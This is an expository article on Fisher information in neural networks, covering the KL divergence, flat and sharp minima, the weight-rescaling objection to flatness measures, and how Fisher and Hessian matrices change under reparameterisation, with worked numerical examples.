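# Fisher information as a measure of what neural network weights store, and what reparameterisation does to it

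## Networks as probability models, and the Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix is a square table of numbers that measures how strongly a statistical model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. It is named after Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who asked in the 1920s how much observations can reveal about an unknown quantity. In machine learning, the model is usually a neural network and the parameters are its weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Sun (2025), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, lists faster training, pruning (deleting weights a network can do without), and keeping a network from losing its skill at one task while it trains on another among the matrix's uses in machine learning. Some researchers also use it to measure how much information the weights store from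 training.

### From an input to probabilities

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants (the biases, which also count as weights), and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. If the network is a classifier, its last layer outputs one number for each possible class. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

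pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Language models work the same way, with a very large number of classes. The network outputs a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

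A classifier is therefore a probability model, where p(y | x, θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to label y on input x. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(y | x, θ) over the training examples, with y the correct label. In the example above, the input adds 0.41 to the sum if the correct class is the one with probability 0.665, and 2.41 if it is the one with probability 0.090. These values use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

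In statistics, the likelihood of the weights is the probability that the model gives to all the observed labels together. For independent examples, it is the product of the separate probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Reversing the sign of that sum and dividing by the number of examples gives the cross-entropy loss. The weights with the lowest loss are therefore those with the highest likelihood. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the squared error used in regression is also a negative log-likelihood, for a model whose output is the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance.

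### Slope and curvature

The gradient of the loss lists its slope along each weight, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and a small step dθ raises the loss by about ½ dθᵀH dθ, which is half the sum of Hᵢⱼ dθᵢ dθⱼ over all i and j.

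An eigenvector of such a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For the Hessian, each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it is zero if any eigenvalue is zero.

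### How far a small step moves the predictions

The Hessian describes the loss. The Fisher matrix describes the predictions themselves, and defining it takes a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all labels y

The KL divergence between P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. For example, between a 90/10 forecast and a 50/50 forecast it is 0.37 nats in one direction and 0.51 in the other. For two settings of a network's weights, the divergence is the KL divergence between their predicted distributions, averaged over inputs.

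Now write g for the gradient, with respect to the weights, of log p(y | x, θ). Statisticians call g the score. The Fisher information matrix is

F = the average of g gᵀ, over inputs x and over labels y drawn from p(y | x, θ)

The product g gᵀ is a table with one row and one column for each weight. Each entry is the slope for its row's weight times the slope for its column's weight. The labels in the average come from the model's own predictions.

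The link between F and the KL divergence comes from expanding KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ+dθ) in powers of the step dθ. The constant term is zero, because at dθ = 0 the two distributions are the same. The linear term is zero as well: the divergence is never negative, so dθ = 0 is a minimum, and slopes vanish at a minimum. That leaves the quadratic term, ½ dθᵀM dθ, where M is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence. Only the log-probability of the shifted model depends on dθ, so M is the average of −∇² log p, with labels drawn from the unshifted model. To see that M equals F, differentiate log p twice:

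∇² log p = (∇²p) / p − g gᵀ

Averaging under the model weights each label by p, which cancels the division. The first term becomes the sum of ∇²p over all labels, and since the probabilities always add up to 1, that sum is zero. Only −g gᵀ survives, so M = F and

KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ+dθ) ≈ ½ dθᵀF dθ

*A guide to choosing data compression methods for cosmological inference* (2026) gives the same expansion for astronomers, while *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) instead defines Fisher information as this second derivative. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, adds that swapping the two distributions leaves the quadratic term unchanged. The asymmetry of the KL divergence affects only the higher-order terms, so for small steps F behaves like a rule for measuring squared distance.

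Some papers leave out the factor of ½. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) gives the divergence as dθᵀF dθ, which is twice the correct value under the paper's own definition of F. The missing factor doesn't affect comparisons between directions, but it matters when the result is a number of nats.

Soen and Sun (2021) note in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning* that the second-derivative form of F fails for networks built from ReLU units, because a ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, has a kink at zero. The definition through g gᵀ needs only first derivatives.

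### One logit, worked through

With two classes only the difference between the two logits matters, so a single logit z can serve as the only parameter, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) as the probability of the first class. The slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p. Averaging the squared slopes over labels drawn from the model gives

F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

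At p = 0.9 the Fisher information is 0.09. Increasing the logit by 0.1 moves the probability from 0.900 to about 0.909. The formula gives a KL divergence of ½ × 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.00045 nats, and the exact value is 0.00044.

| Probability p | Shift in the logit | F = p(1 − p) | ½ F × shift² (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.00045 | 0.00044 |
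| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.000050 | 0.000048 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

The same small change in the logit changes an undecided prediction about 25 times as much, in nats, as one that is already 99% certain. The last row shows the limit of the approximation, with the formula overestimating the change by about 30% for a shift of 1.

### The matrix for a whole network

With more than two classes, take the logits themselves as the parameters for a moment. The slope of log p for label y with respect to logit i is 1 − pᵢ if i is the label and −pᵢ if it is not. Averaging the products of these slopes gives the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) proves it entry by entry: pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ off it. For the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 the matrix is

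| | logit 1 | logit 2 | logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit 1 | 0.223 | −0.163 | −0.060 |
| logit 2 | −0.163 | 0.185 | −0.022 |
| logit 3 | −0.060 | −0.022 | 0.082 |

Each row adds up to zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives the same matrix for next-token predictions in language models. Sun shows that the trace of this matrix is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so it shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. The trace is 0.49 here, but 0.04 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

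To get from logits to weights, let J be the Jacobian of the logits, a table with a row for each logit and a column for each weight, whose entries are the rates at which each weight moves each logit. By the chain rule the score with respect to the weights is Jᵀ times the score with respect to the logits, and so

F = the average over inputs of Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

J maps a change in the weights to a change in the logits, and the middle matrix maps that to a change in the predicted distribution. For regression with squared error and unit variance, the middle matrix is the identity, so F is the average of JᵀJ.

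A network with a million weights is small by current standards, but its F has a trillion entries. Martens describes how to multiply F by a vector without storing F, using one linearised forward pass through the network and one ordinary backward pass. The trace is even easier to compute because it is the average squared length of the score, which one can estimate by sampling labels from the model.

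F also has many zero eigenvalues in a large network. Each input contributes a matrix whose rank (its number of nonzero eigenvalues) is at most the number of classes minus one. With ten classes and 60,000 inputs, F therefore has a rank of at most 540,000. A network with more weights than that must have directions in which a small step leaves its predictions on those inputs unchanged, to first order. A matrix with a zero eigenvalue is singular, meaning that it has no inverse and its determinant is zero.

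### Inputs but no labels

The formula for F uses the inputs, through J and p, and averages over labels drawn from the model rather than the true labels. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) writes this average as a sum over the classes, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it does not require sampling. Replacing every training label with a random one, while keeping the weights fixed, would in general change the loss and the Hessian but not F. The true labels affect F only by influencing the weights during training.

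Many programs use the training labels instead of the model's, which gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues warn that statisticians often use the same name for F itself when the inputs come from a finite sample. Some papers sum over inputs, as Sun does, and others average, as Martens does, so their matrices for the same network differ by a factor equal to the number of inputs.

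### What Fisher's information measured

Fisher (1922) set out to give the estimation of unknown quantities a rigorous basis. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, traces much of the modern vocabulary of statistics, including "likelihood", to that paper, though Francis Edgeworth had published similar ideas in 1908. Fisher defined the efficiency of a statistic as the share of the available relevant information that it uses, where "information" means information in the data about a parameter.

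The Cramér–Rao bound limits how precisely data can determine a parameter. If a parameter has Fisher information F per observation, any unbiased estimator of it (one that is right on average) has variance of at least 1/(nF) after n independent observations. With several parameters, F is a matrix and the lower bound on the estimator's covariance matrix is F⁻¹/n. For example, if a weather station forecasts either rain or sun, and the unknown parameter is the probability p of rain, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)). With 100 forecasts, the standard error can't be below 0.03 if p is 0.9, or below 0.05 if p is 0.5. In most large networks F is singular, so it has no inverse, and no amount of data on the same inputs can determine the weights along directions that don't change the predictions.

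The bound applies only to unbiased estimators. Fisher also claimed that no estimator at all could do better in large samples, but this claim has exceptions. Joseph Hodges found one in 1951: average the data, then shrink the average towards zero whenever it is already close to zero. If the true mean is exactly zero, this estimator beats the limit. *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference* (Vos, 2026) calculates how much worse it can do elsewhere at finite sample sizes. With 1,000 observations and shrinkage by half, its mean squared error for some true means near zero is six times that of the plain average. Vos argues that 1/(nF), the inverse of the Fisher information in the whole sample, is only an approximation when treated as the variance of an estimator. The information itself, as the variance of the score, is exact at every sample size.

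Fisher information also differs from the information that Claude Shannon later defined, which is the average number of bits someone learns by reading a message. *From Classical to Quantum Information Geometry* (2023) illustrates the difference with the two-forecast station. At even odds, a forecast carries the most Shannon information, one bit, and the least Fisher information about the probability of rain. As the probability approaches 0 or 1, the Shannon information falls and the Fisher information grows.

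That result seems to contradict the worked example above, where F = p(1 − p) was largest at even odds. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but the parameter is the probability in one and its logit in the other. Yet the literature often describes the Fisher matrix as unaffected by the choice of parameter. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Boltzmann Machine and Deep Learning via A Confident Information First Principle*, write that it, "as a distance metric, is invariant to re-parameterization". If the information stored in a network is a fact about the network, its amount should not depend on the coordinates chosen for the weights. Can the Fisher matrix, or anything computed from it, measure stored information independently of those coordinates?

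## Flat minima and the rescaling objection

Training usually stops near a minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small step lowers the loss. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if it rises quickly. Since the 1990s many researchers have argued that networks at flat minima store less information and generalise better, that is, do better on examples outside the training set. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that anyone can make a minimum sharper without changing what the network computes. How far the objection applies depends on the measure of flatness.

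### Three ways to measure flatness

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the training error stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues measure flatness as the volume of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss is less than ε above its value at the minimum, where ε is a chosen tolerance. A larger volume means a flatter minimum.

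Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, instead searched for the highest loss close to the minimum:

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss nearby − loss at the minimum) / (1 + loss at the minimum)

"Nearby" means a box in which each weight θᵢ can move by up to ε(|θᵢ| + 1), with ε set to 0.001 or 0.0005. To simplify the proofs, Dinh and colleagues replace the box with a ball of radius ε and drop the factor of 100.

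The third approach measures sharpness by the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H. It is closely related to the ball measure, because within a small ball of radius ε the loss rises by at most about ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue. Keskar and colleagues searched a box because finding the eigenvalues of a large network's Hessian required too much computation.

### Why flat minima should need fewer bits

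The argument for flat minima is that their weights can be written with fewer digits than those of sharp minima, because coarse rounding raises the loss only slightly. According to the minimum description length principle, among models that fit the data, those with shorter descriptions tend to generalise better.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber considered a box around the trained weights, with sides parallel to the weight axes, inside which the network's outputs barely change. If weight i can move by Δᵢ in either direction, a sender can describe it by halving the range of allowed values until it fits inside the box, writing one bit for each halving. The total is about −Σ log₂ Δᵢ bits plus a constant, so a weight that can be rounded twice as coarsely takes one bit fewer.

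Their training method minimised the training error plus a multiple of this code length. They tested it on a small classification task where noise makes an error rate below 9.27% impossible. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained with the new method ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. But the method also pruned each network from 20 hidden units to effectively one, so the improvement could come from the smaller network as much as from flatness.

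### Small and large batches

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of training examples at each step. Larger batches give less noisy estimates and are easier to spread over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that they often led to worse test results. Keskar and colleagues tested whether sharpness could explain this. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the training set, using Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. They trained each network at each batch size from five random starting points, continuing until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

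| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
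| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

The sharpness values are for ε = 0.001. Large-batch minima were 9 to 220 times as sharp as small-batch minima and had lower test accuracy on every network. A maximum over all directions might reflect a single unusual direction, so Keskar and colleagues repeated the search in random 100-dimensional subspaces, where the large-batch minima were still 12 to 84 times as sharp. They also found that the loss rose steeply only within a subspace containing about 5% of the dimensions.

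Their explanation was that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp basins, while large batches have too little noise to do so. To test this, they trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the data), saved the weights after each epoch, and continued training from each saved copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs settled in sharp basins and were inaccurate. Later copies settled in flatter basins and were more accurate, which suggests that the small batches had already moved the weights into a flat basin.

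One of their own experiments counts against a tight link between sharpness and test accuracy. When they added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the images to the training data, the deep networks trained with large batches had slightly higher test accuracy than those trained with small ones, at 90.3% against 89.8% on CIFAR-10 and 65.9% against 63.1% on CIFAR-100. The large-batch minima were still sharp, with sharpness values of 469 and 271, although these aren't strictly comparable with the values in the table because the extra images change the loss function.

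Later work also weakened the link between batch size and generalisation. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), researchers traced the generalisation gap to large batches allowing fewer weight updates, and closed it by adjusting the training schedule. With such adjustments, batches of up to 8,192 images did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Networks trained with large batches therefore don't have to generalise badly, although this leaves open whether sharpness predicts generalisation when a gap does appear.

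### Making a minimum sharper without changing the function

Dinh and colleagues start from the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α. A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs has weights θ₁ into that layer and weights θ₂ out of it. For any positive α, the weights (αθ₁, θ₂/α) compute the same function as (θ₁, θ₂), so the two networks have the same training loss and the same test loss.

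Their Hessians differ. Since L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, θ₂/α) for all weights, one can differentiate both sides and apply the chain rule. The slopes at the rescaled point are the old slopes divided by α in the first layer and multiplied by α in the second. Differentiating again gives

H(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = D H(θ₁, θ₂) D, with D = diag(1/α, α)

where 1/α applies to every weight in θ₁ and α to every weight in θ₂. Entries of H for two first-layer weights shrink by a factor of α², entries for two second-layer weights grow by α², and entries that pair a weight from each layer stay the same.

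At a minimum H has no negative eigenvalues, so unless H is zero, its trace is positive and so is at least one diagonal entry γ. If γ belongs to a first-layer weight, rescaling changes it to γ/α², which grows without limit as α approaches zero. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it also grows without limit, as does the trace. If γ belongs to a second-layer weight, increasing α has the same effect. Every minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has equivalent minima that are arbitrarily sharp.

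Dinh and colleagues extend the result to networks with more layers, where one rescaling can raise many eigenvalues together. If H has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, at least r − m of them can be made to exceed any chosen bound. This extension matters because the largest eigenvalue describes only one direction, and a defender of flatness might reply that a single steep direction matters little.

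The ball measure fails as well. We can choose α so that αθ₁ has length ε. The ball of radius ε around the rescaled weights then includes a point where the whole first layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The highest loss in the ball is therefore at least the loss of the best constant guess, which is usually high. The same argument applies to the box that Keskar and colleagues used when they searched in all directions.

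The volume measure fails in a different way, because it makes every minimum infinitely flat. Around any minimum there is a small box in which the loss stays within the tolerance. Rescaling by α moves this box without changing the losses in it and multiplies its volume by α^(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If the layers differ in size, the volume can grow without limit. If they are the same size, a large enough α gives a box of equal volume that doesn't overlap the original, and repeating the rescaling gives infinitely many such boxes. A continuous path of rescalings connects them all, so they belong to a single region of infinite volume.

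Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar failure for sharpness in a random subspace, the other measure in the batch-size experiment, except in networks with weight normalisation. This method writes each weight vector as w = s·v/‖v‖ and trains the scale s and the vector v. Multiplying v by a positive number leaves w unchanged, so lengthening v can make the minimum arbitrarily flat with respect to v, and shortening v can make it arbitrarily sharp. Lengthening v also brings the random-subspace sharpness arbitrarily close to zero.

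Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard size, similarly allows weights to be rescaled without changing the loss. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) notes that most normalisation layers make the loss independent of the scale of most weights. All six networks in the batch-size experiment used batch normalisation. The box in that experiment grows with |θᵢ| + 1, which compensates for scale when weights are much larger than 1 but hardly at all when they are much smaller.

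### A network with two weights

The smallest example has one weight in each layer and no ReLU, so that f(x) = abx. Let the target be x itself and let the inputs satisfy E[x²] = 1. The loss, half the mean squared error, is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

It is zero wherever ab = 1, which is a pair of curves in the plane of a and b. Every point on them computes f(x) = x. Differentiating twice gives b² for a, a² for b, and 2ab − 1 for the mixed entry, so when ab = 1

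H = [ b² 1 ; 1 a² ]

The determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero, along the curve. The other equals the trace, a² + b².

| Weights (a, b) | Nonzero eigenvalue of H | Rise in loss for a step of 0.01 in the steepest direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.0001 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.0002 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.005 |
| (100, 0.01) | 10,000 | 0.5 |

The function is the same in every row. The formula DHD gives the same answer. With α = 10, it turns H at (1, 1), a matrix of ones, into the matrix with 0.01 and 100 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere.

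The Fisher matrix has the same problem. If ab·x is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, then F is the average of JᵀJ with J = (bx, ax), and this equals H whenever ab = 1. The trace of F therefore also rises from 2 to 100.01 while the predictions stay the same.

The volume is infinite here too. The loss stays below 0.005 as long as ab is between 0.9 and 1.1, which is a strip of width 0.2/a at each a. The strip's area from a = 1 to a = 10 is 0.2 × ln 10, about 0.46. The area is the same from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000.

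Unlike all three measures, the code length of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber stays the same, to first order, when the weights (a, b) are rescaled from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), even though the largest eigenvalue grows fifty-fold. Suppose the output coefficient ab can change by 0.1. In the largest box at (1, 1), each weight can move by 0.05. In the largest box at (10, 0.1), a can move by 0.5 and b by only 0.005. Weight a therefore needs 3.3 fewer bits and weight b needs 3.3 more, which leaves the total unchanged.

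The cancellation is exact because the two layers have the same number of weights. A network with 784 inputs, 40 hidden units, 10 outputs and no biases has 31,360 weights in its first layer and 400 in its second. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's would shorten the code by 30,960 bits without changing the function. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber kept weights between −30 and 30 in their experiments, which limits the possible rescaling, but the number of bits would still depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

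### What the objection refutes

A minimum that is sharp by any of the Hessian or ball measures need not generalise badly, because any network that generalises well has a sharp counterpart that generalises equally well. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) goes further and takes this result as a reason to doubt that flatness predicts generalisation. Dinh and colleagues were more cautious. They accepted that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalise well tend to be flatter, and concluded that flatness needs a more careful definition.

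Rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum sharper without changing the function the network computes. Flatness can still correlate with generalisation among trained networks, depending on whether training ever reaches the rescaled points.

Rescaling can sharpen a minimum without limit but can flatten it only so far. In the two-weight network, a² + b² is never less than 2 when ab = 1, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are the flattest points. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) makes a similar point about larger networks, where rescaling whole layers doesn't change the ratio between curvatures within a layer and so can't turn every sharp minimum into a flat one. Weight normalisation removes this limit.

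### Where training ends up

For the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps moves a at the rate −(ab − 1)b and b at the rate −(ab − 1)a. This changes a² and b² at the same rate, so a² − b² keeps its initial value c throughout training. When training reaches ab = 1, the nonzero eigenvalue is √(c² + 4). Equal initial weights give an eigenvalue of 2. Ending at (10, 0.1) requires c = 99.99, so a must start close to 10 or above it.

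Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that when a ReLU network of any depth is trained in infinitesimally small steps, the squared length of each hidden unit's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant. Standard initialisation makes these differences small, so training in small steps does not drift to extreme rescalings.

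Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied the two-weight network with noisy targets. They showed that the noise in SGD makes a² − b² decay towards zero, at a rate proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, which moves the network towards its flattest version. If the targets are exactly x, the noise disappears at the minimum and the decay stops there.

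In larger networks, the effect is not consistently linked to flatness. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that, under mild conditions, each family of rescaled equivalents contains a single point towards which SGD moves, where the gradient noise is balanced across layers. They use the same mechanism to explain both sharpening and flattening during training.

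The step size also rules out some minima. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies a small displacement from a minimum along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the eigenvalue, so the displacement grows if λ exceeds 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, a displacement at (1, 1) along the steepest direction shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step, while at (10, 0.1) it grows ninefold and the weights move away from the minimum. Staying at (10, 0.1) requires a step size below 0.02. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that when training uses the full dataset at each step, the largest eigenvalue typically rises to 2/η and then hovers at or just above that value.

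Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, tried the rescaling on a small ReLU network. They trained it on 500 images of digits until it made no training errors, then for another 500 epochs. Next they multiplied the weights of one layer by 5.9 and divided those of the next by the same number. The sharpness jumped, but under further SGD it quickly fell back, and the network returned to nearly the same function. This suggests that ordinary training rarely reaches such extreme points, although the evidence comes from one small network. They also found that switching from SGD to Adam could break the correlation between flatness and generalisation without manual rescaling.

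Milder differences in scale arise in ordinary training and can reverse a comparison of flatness. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) trained a nine-layer network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, using batches of 128 and 8,192. They plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions and found the small-batch minimum wide and the large-batch one sharp, as in the earlier experiment. When they added weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, the large-batch minimum became the flatter of the two. The small-batch network generalised better with and without weight decay.

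The small-batch minima had looked sharper because their weights were smaller. Small batches mean more updates per epoch, so weight decay shrinks the weights more often, and a step of fixed size is then a larger relative change. When Li and colleagues scaled each step to the size of the weights it changes, the large-batch minima again looked sharper, though only slightly, and sharper minima again had higher test error.

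## What reparameterisation changes and what it leaves alone

At a minimum of the loss, reparameterisation affects the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix F and the Hessian H in the same way. In the two-weight network, for example, rescaling the weights raises the nonzero eigenvalue of F exactly as much as that of H. Researchers often recommend F over H on the grounds that Fisher information is invariant under reparameterisation and the Hessian's eigenvalues are not. But the invariance applies to the lengths that F assigns to small steps, so this argument compares lengths under F with eigenvalues of H.

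### How the two matrices transform

Suppose we can describe a model with either parameters θ or parameters ψ = φ(θ), where φ is smooth and has a smooth inverse. For example, θ might be a standard deviation and ψ its logarithm. Each θ gives the same predictions as its corresponding ψ. Let J be the Jacobian of φ, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂ψᵢ/∂θⱼ. (This is not the Jacobian of the logits that appeared in the formula for F.) A small step dθ in the old coordinates is the step dψ = J dθ in the new ones.

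F is the average of g gᵀ, where g is the score, the gradient of the log-probability. By the chain rule, the slope along ψᵢ is the sum over k of ∂θₖ/∂ψᵢ times the slope along θₖ. The rates ∂θₖ/∂ψᵢ are the entries of J⁻¹, so the new score is g′ = J⁻ᵀg, where J⁻ᵀ is the transpose of J⁻¹. J doesn't depend on the input or the label, so it comes out of the average:

F′ = average of g′g′ᵀ = J⁻ᵀ F J⁻¹

The matrix has changed, but the length of a step has not:

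dψᵀ F′ dψ = (J dθ)ᵀ J⁻ᵀ F J⁻¹ (J dθ) = dθᵀ F dθ

A matrix that changes by this rule is called covariant. Zhao and colleagues' claim, quoted earlier, that F is invariant "as a distance metric" is correct if they mean these lengths.

For the Hessian, we have to differentiate the loss twice. The first derivatives follow the same rule as the score. In the second differentiation the product rule adds a term, because the rates ∂θₖ/∂ψᵢ can themselves vary from place to place:

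H′ = J⁻ᵀ H J⁻¹ + Σₖ (∂L/∂θₖ) Bₖ

where Bₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of θₖ with respect to ψ. Martens derives this extra term and notes that it vanishes when φ is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant, or when the gradient of the loss is zero.

Away from a minimum, the extra term can reverse the sign of the curvature. Take the loss L = θ² for positive θ, and let ψ = θ⁴, so L = √ψ. At θ = 1 the second derivative is 2 with respect to θ and −0.25 with respect to ψ. In ψ, the term J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ contributes 2/16 = 0.125 and the extra term contributes −0.375. F can't change sign in this way, because dψᵀF′dψ equals dθᵀF dθ, which is never negative.

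At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the extra term in the transformation rule for the Hessian H disappears, and H follows the same rule as the Fisher information F. Most measures of flatness describe minima, so replacing H with F does not by itself make them independent of the coordinates.

### A coin in two coordinates

A coin can be described by its probability of heads p or by the logit z = log(p/(1 − p)). As the earlier examples showed, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)) in p, which is lowest for a fair coin, and p(1 − p) in z, which is highest for a fair coin. With one parameter, the transformation rule divides the Fisher information in p by J², where J = dz/dp = 1/(p(1 − p)), and this gives p(1 − p), the Fisher information in z.

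| Probability of heads | F in the probability | F in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 0.0099 |

The product of the two columns is 1 in every row. Zhao and colleagues describe the general version for distributions over several binary variables, where the Fisher matrices in two standard coordinate systems are inverses of each other.

A third coordinate is the angle a = 2 arcsin √p, which runs from 0 to π as p runs from 0 to 1. In this coordinate, F is 1 for every coin. So a biased coin can have more Fisher information than a fair one, less, or the same amount, depending on the coordinate.

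The effect of a given change in the coin doesn't depend on the parameterisation. Going from p = 0.90 to p = 0.91 is a step of 0.01 in the probability and 0.116 in the logit. Half of F times the squared step estimates the KL divergence as 0.00056 nats in the probability and 0.00061 nats in the logit. The exact value is 0.00059. The two estimates differ only because the step is finite, and they converge as it shrinks.

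The Fisher length of a path is the sum of √(dθᵀF dθ) over its small steps. For the coin, the length of the full range from p = 0 to 1 is the integral of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which equals π. In terms of the logit z, it is the integral of √(p(1 − p)) over all real z. Substituting dz = dp/(p(1 − p)) turns this into the first integral, so the length is still π. The stretches from p = 0.5 to 0.6 and from p = 0.99 to 1 both have length 0.20. The second covers a hundredth of the range of probabilities but an infinite range of logits.

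The number of coins a statistician can tell apart from their tosses grows in proportion to the total Fisher length. For m tosses that length is π√m, as *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) shows. With 100 tosses it is 31.4, and one unit is about one standard error anywhere on the range, so the statistician can distinguish roughly 30 coins, whichever coordinate they use.

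### Which quantities survive

The rules for F and H determine what happens to everything built from them.

| Quantity | Under ψ = φ(θ) | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between two settings | unchanged | yes |
| Fisher length of a path | unchanged | yes |
| Volume element √(det F) dθ | unchanged | yes |
| Rank of F | unchanged | yes |
| Eigenvalues of F⁻¹H at a minimum, if F has an inverse | unchanged | yes |
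| Entries of F | become the entries of J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹ | no |
| Eigenvalues of F | change, unless J is a rotation or reflection | no |
| Trace of F | becomes the trace of F J⁻¹J⁻ᵀ | no |
| Determinant of F | becomes det F / (det J)² | no |

The KL divergence is invariant because it depends only on the predicted distributions. The rank is invariant because multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes it. The volume element is invariant because √(det F) is divided by |det J|, which cancels the factor in dψ = |det J| dθ.

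Harold Jeffreys proposed using the volume element to define a prior, a probability distribution over parameters chosen before seeing any data. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to √(det F). For the coin, it assigns a probability of 20.5% to values of p between 0.9 and 1, compared with 10% under a uniform prior on p. A uniform prior on the logit is impossible because the logit's range is infinite. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) works out the Jeffreys prior in p, converts it to the logit, and gets the same density as it does by applying Jeffreys' rule to the logit directly. The rule fails if F is singular.

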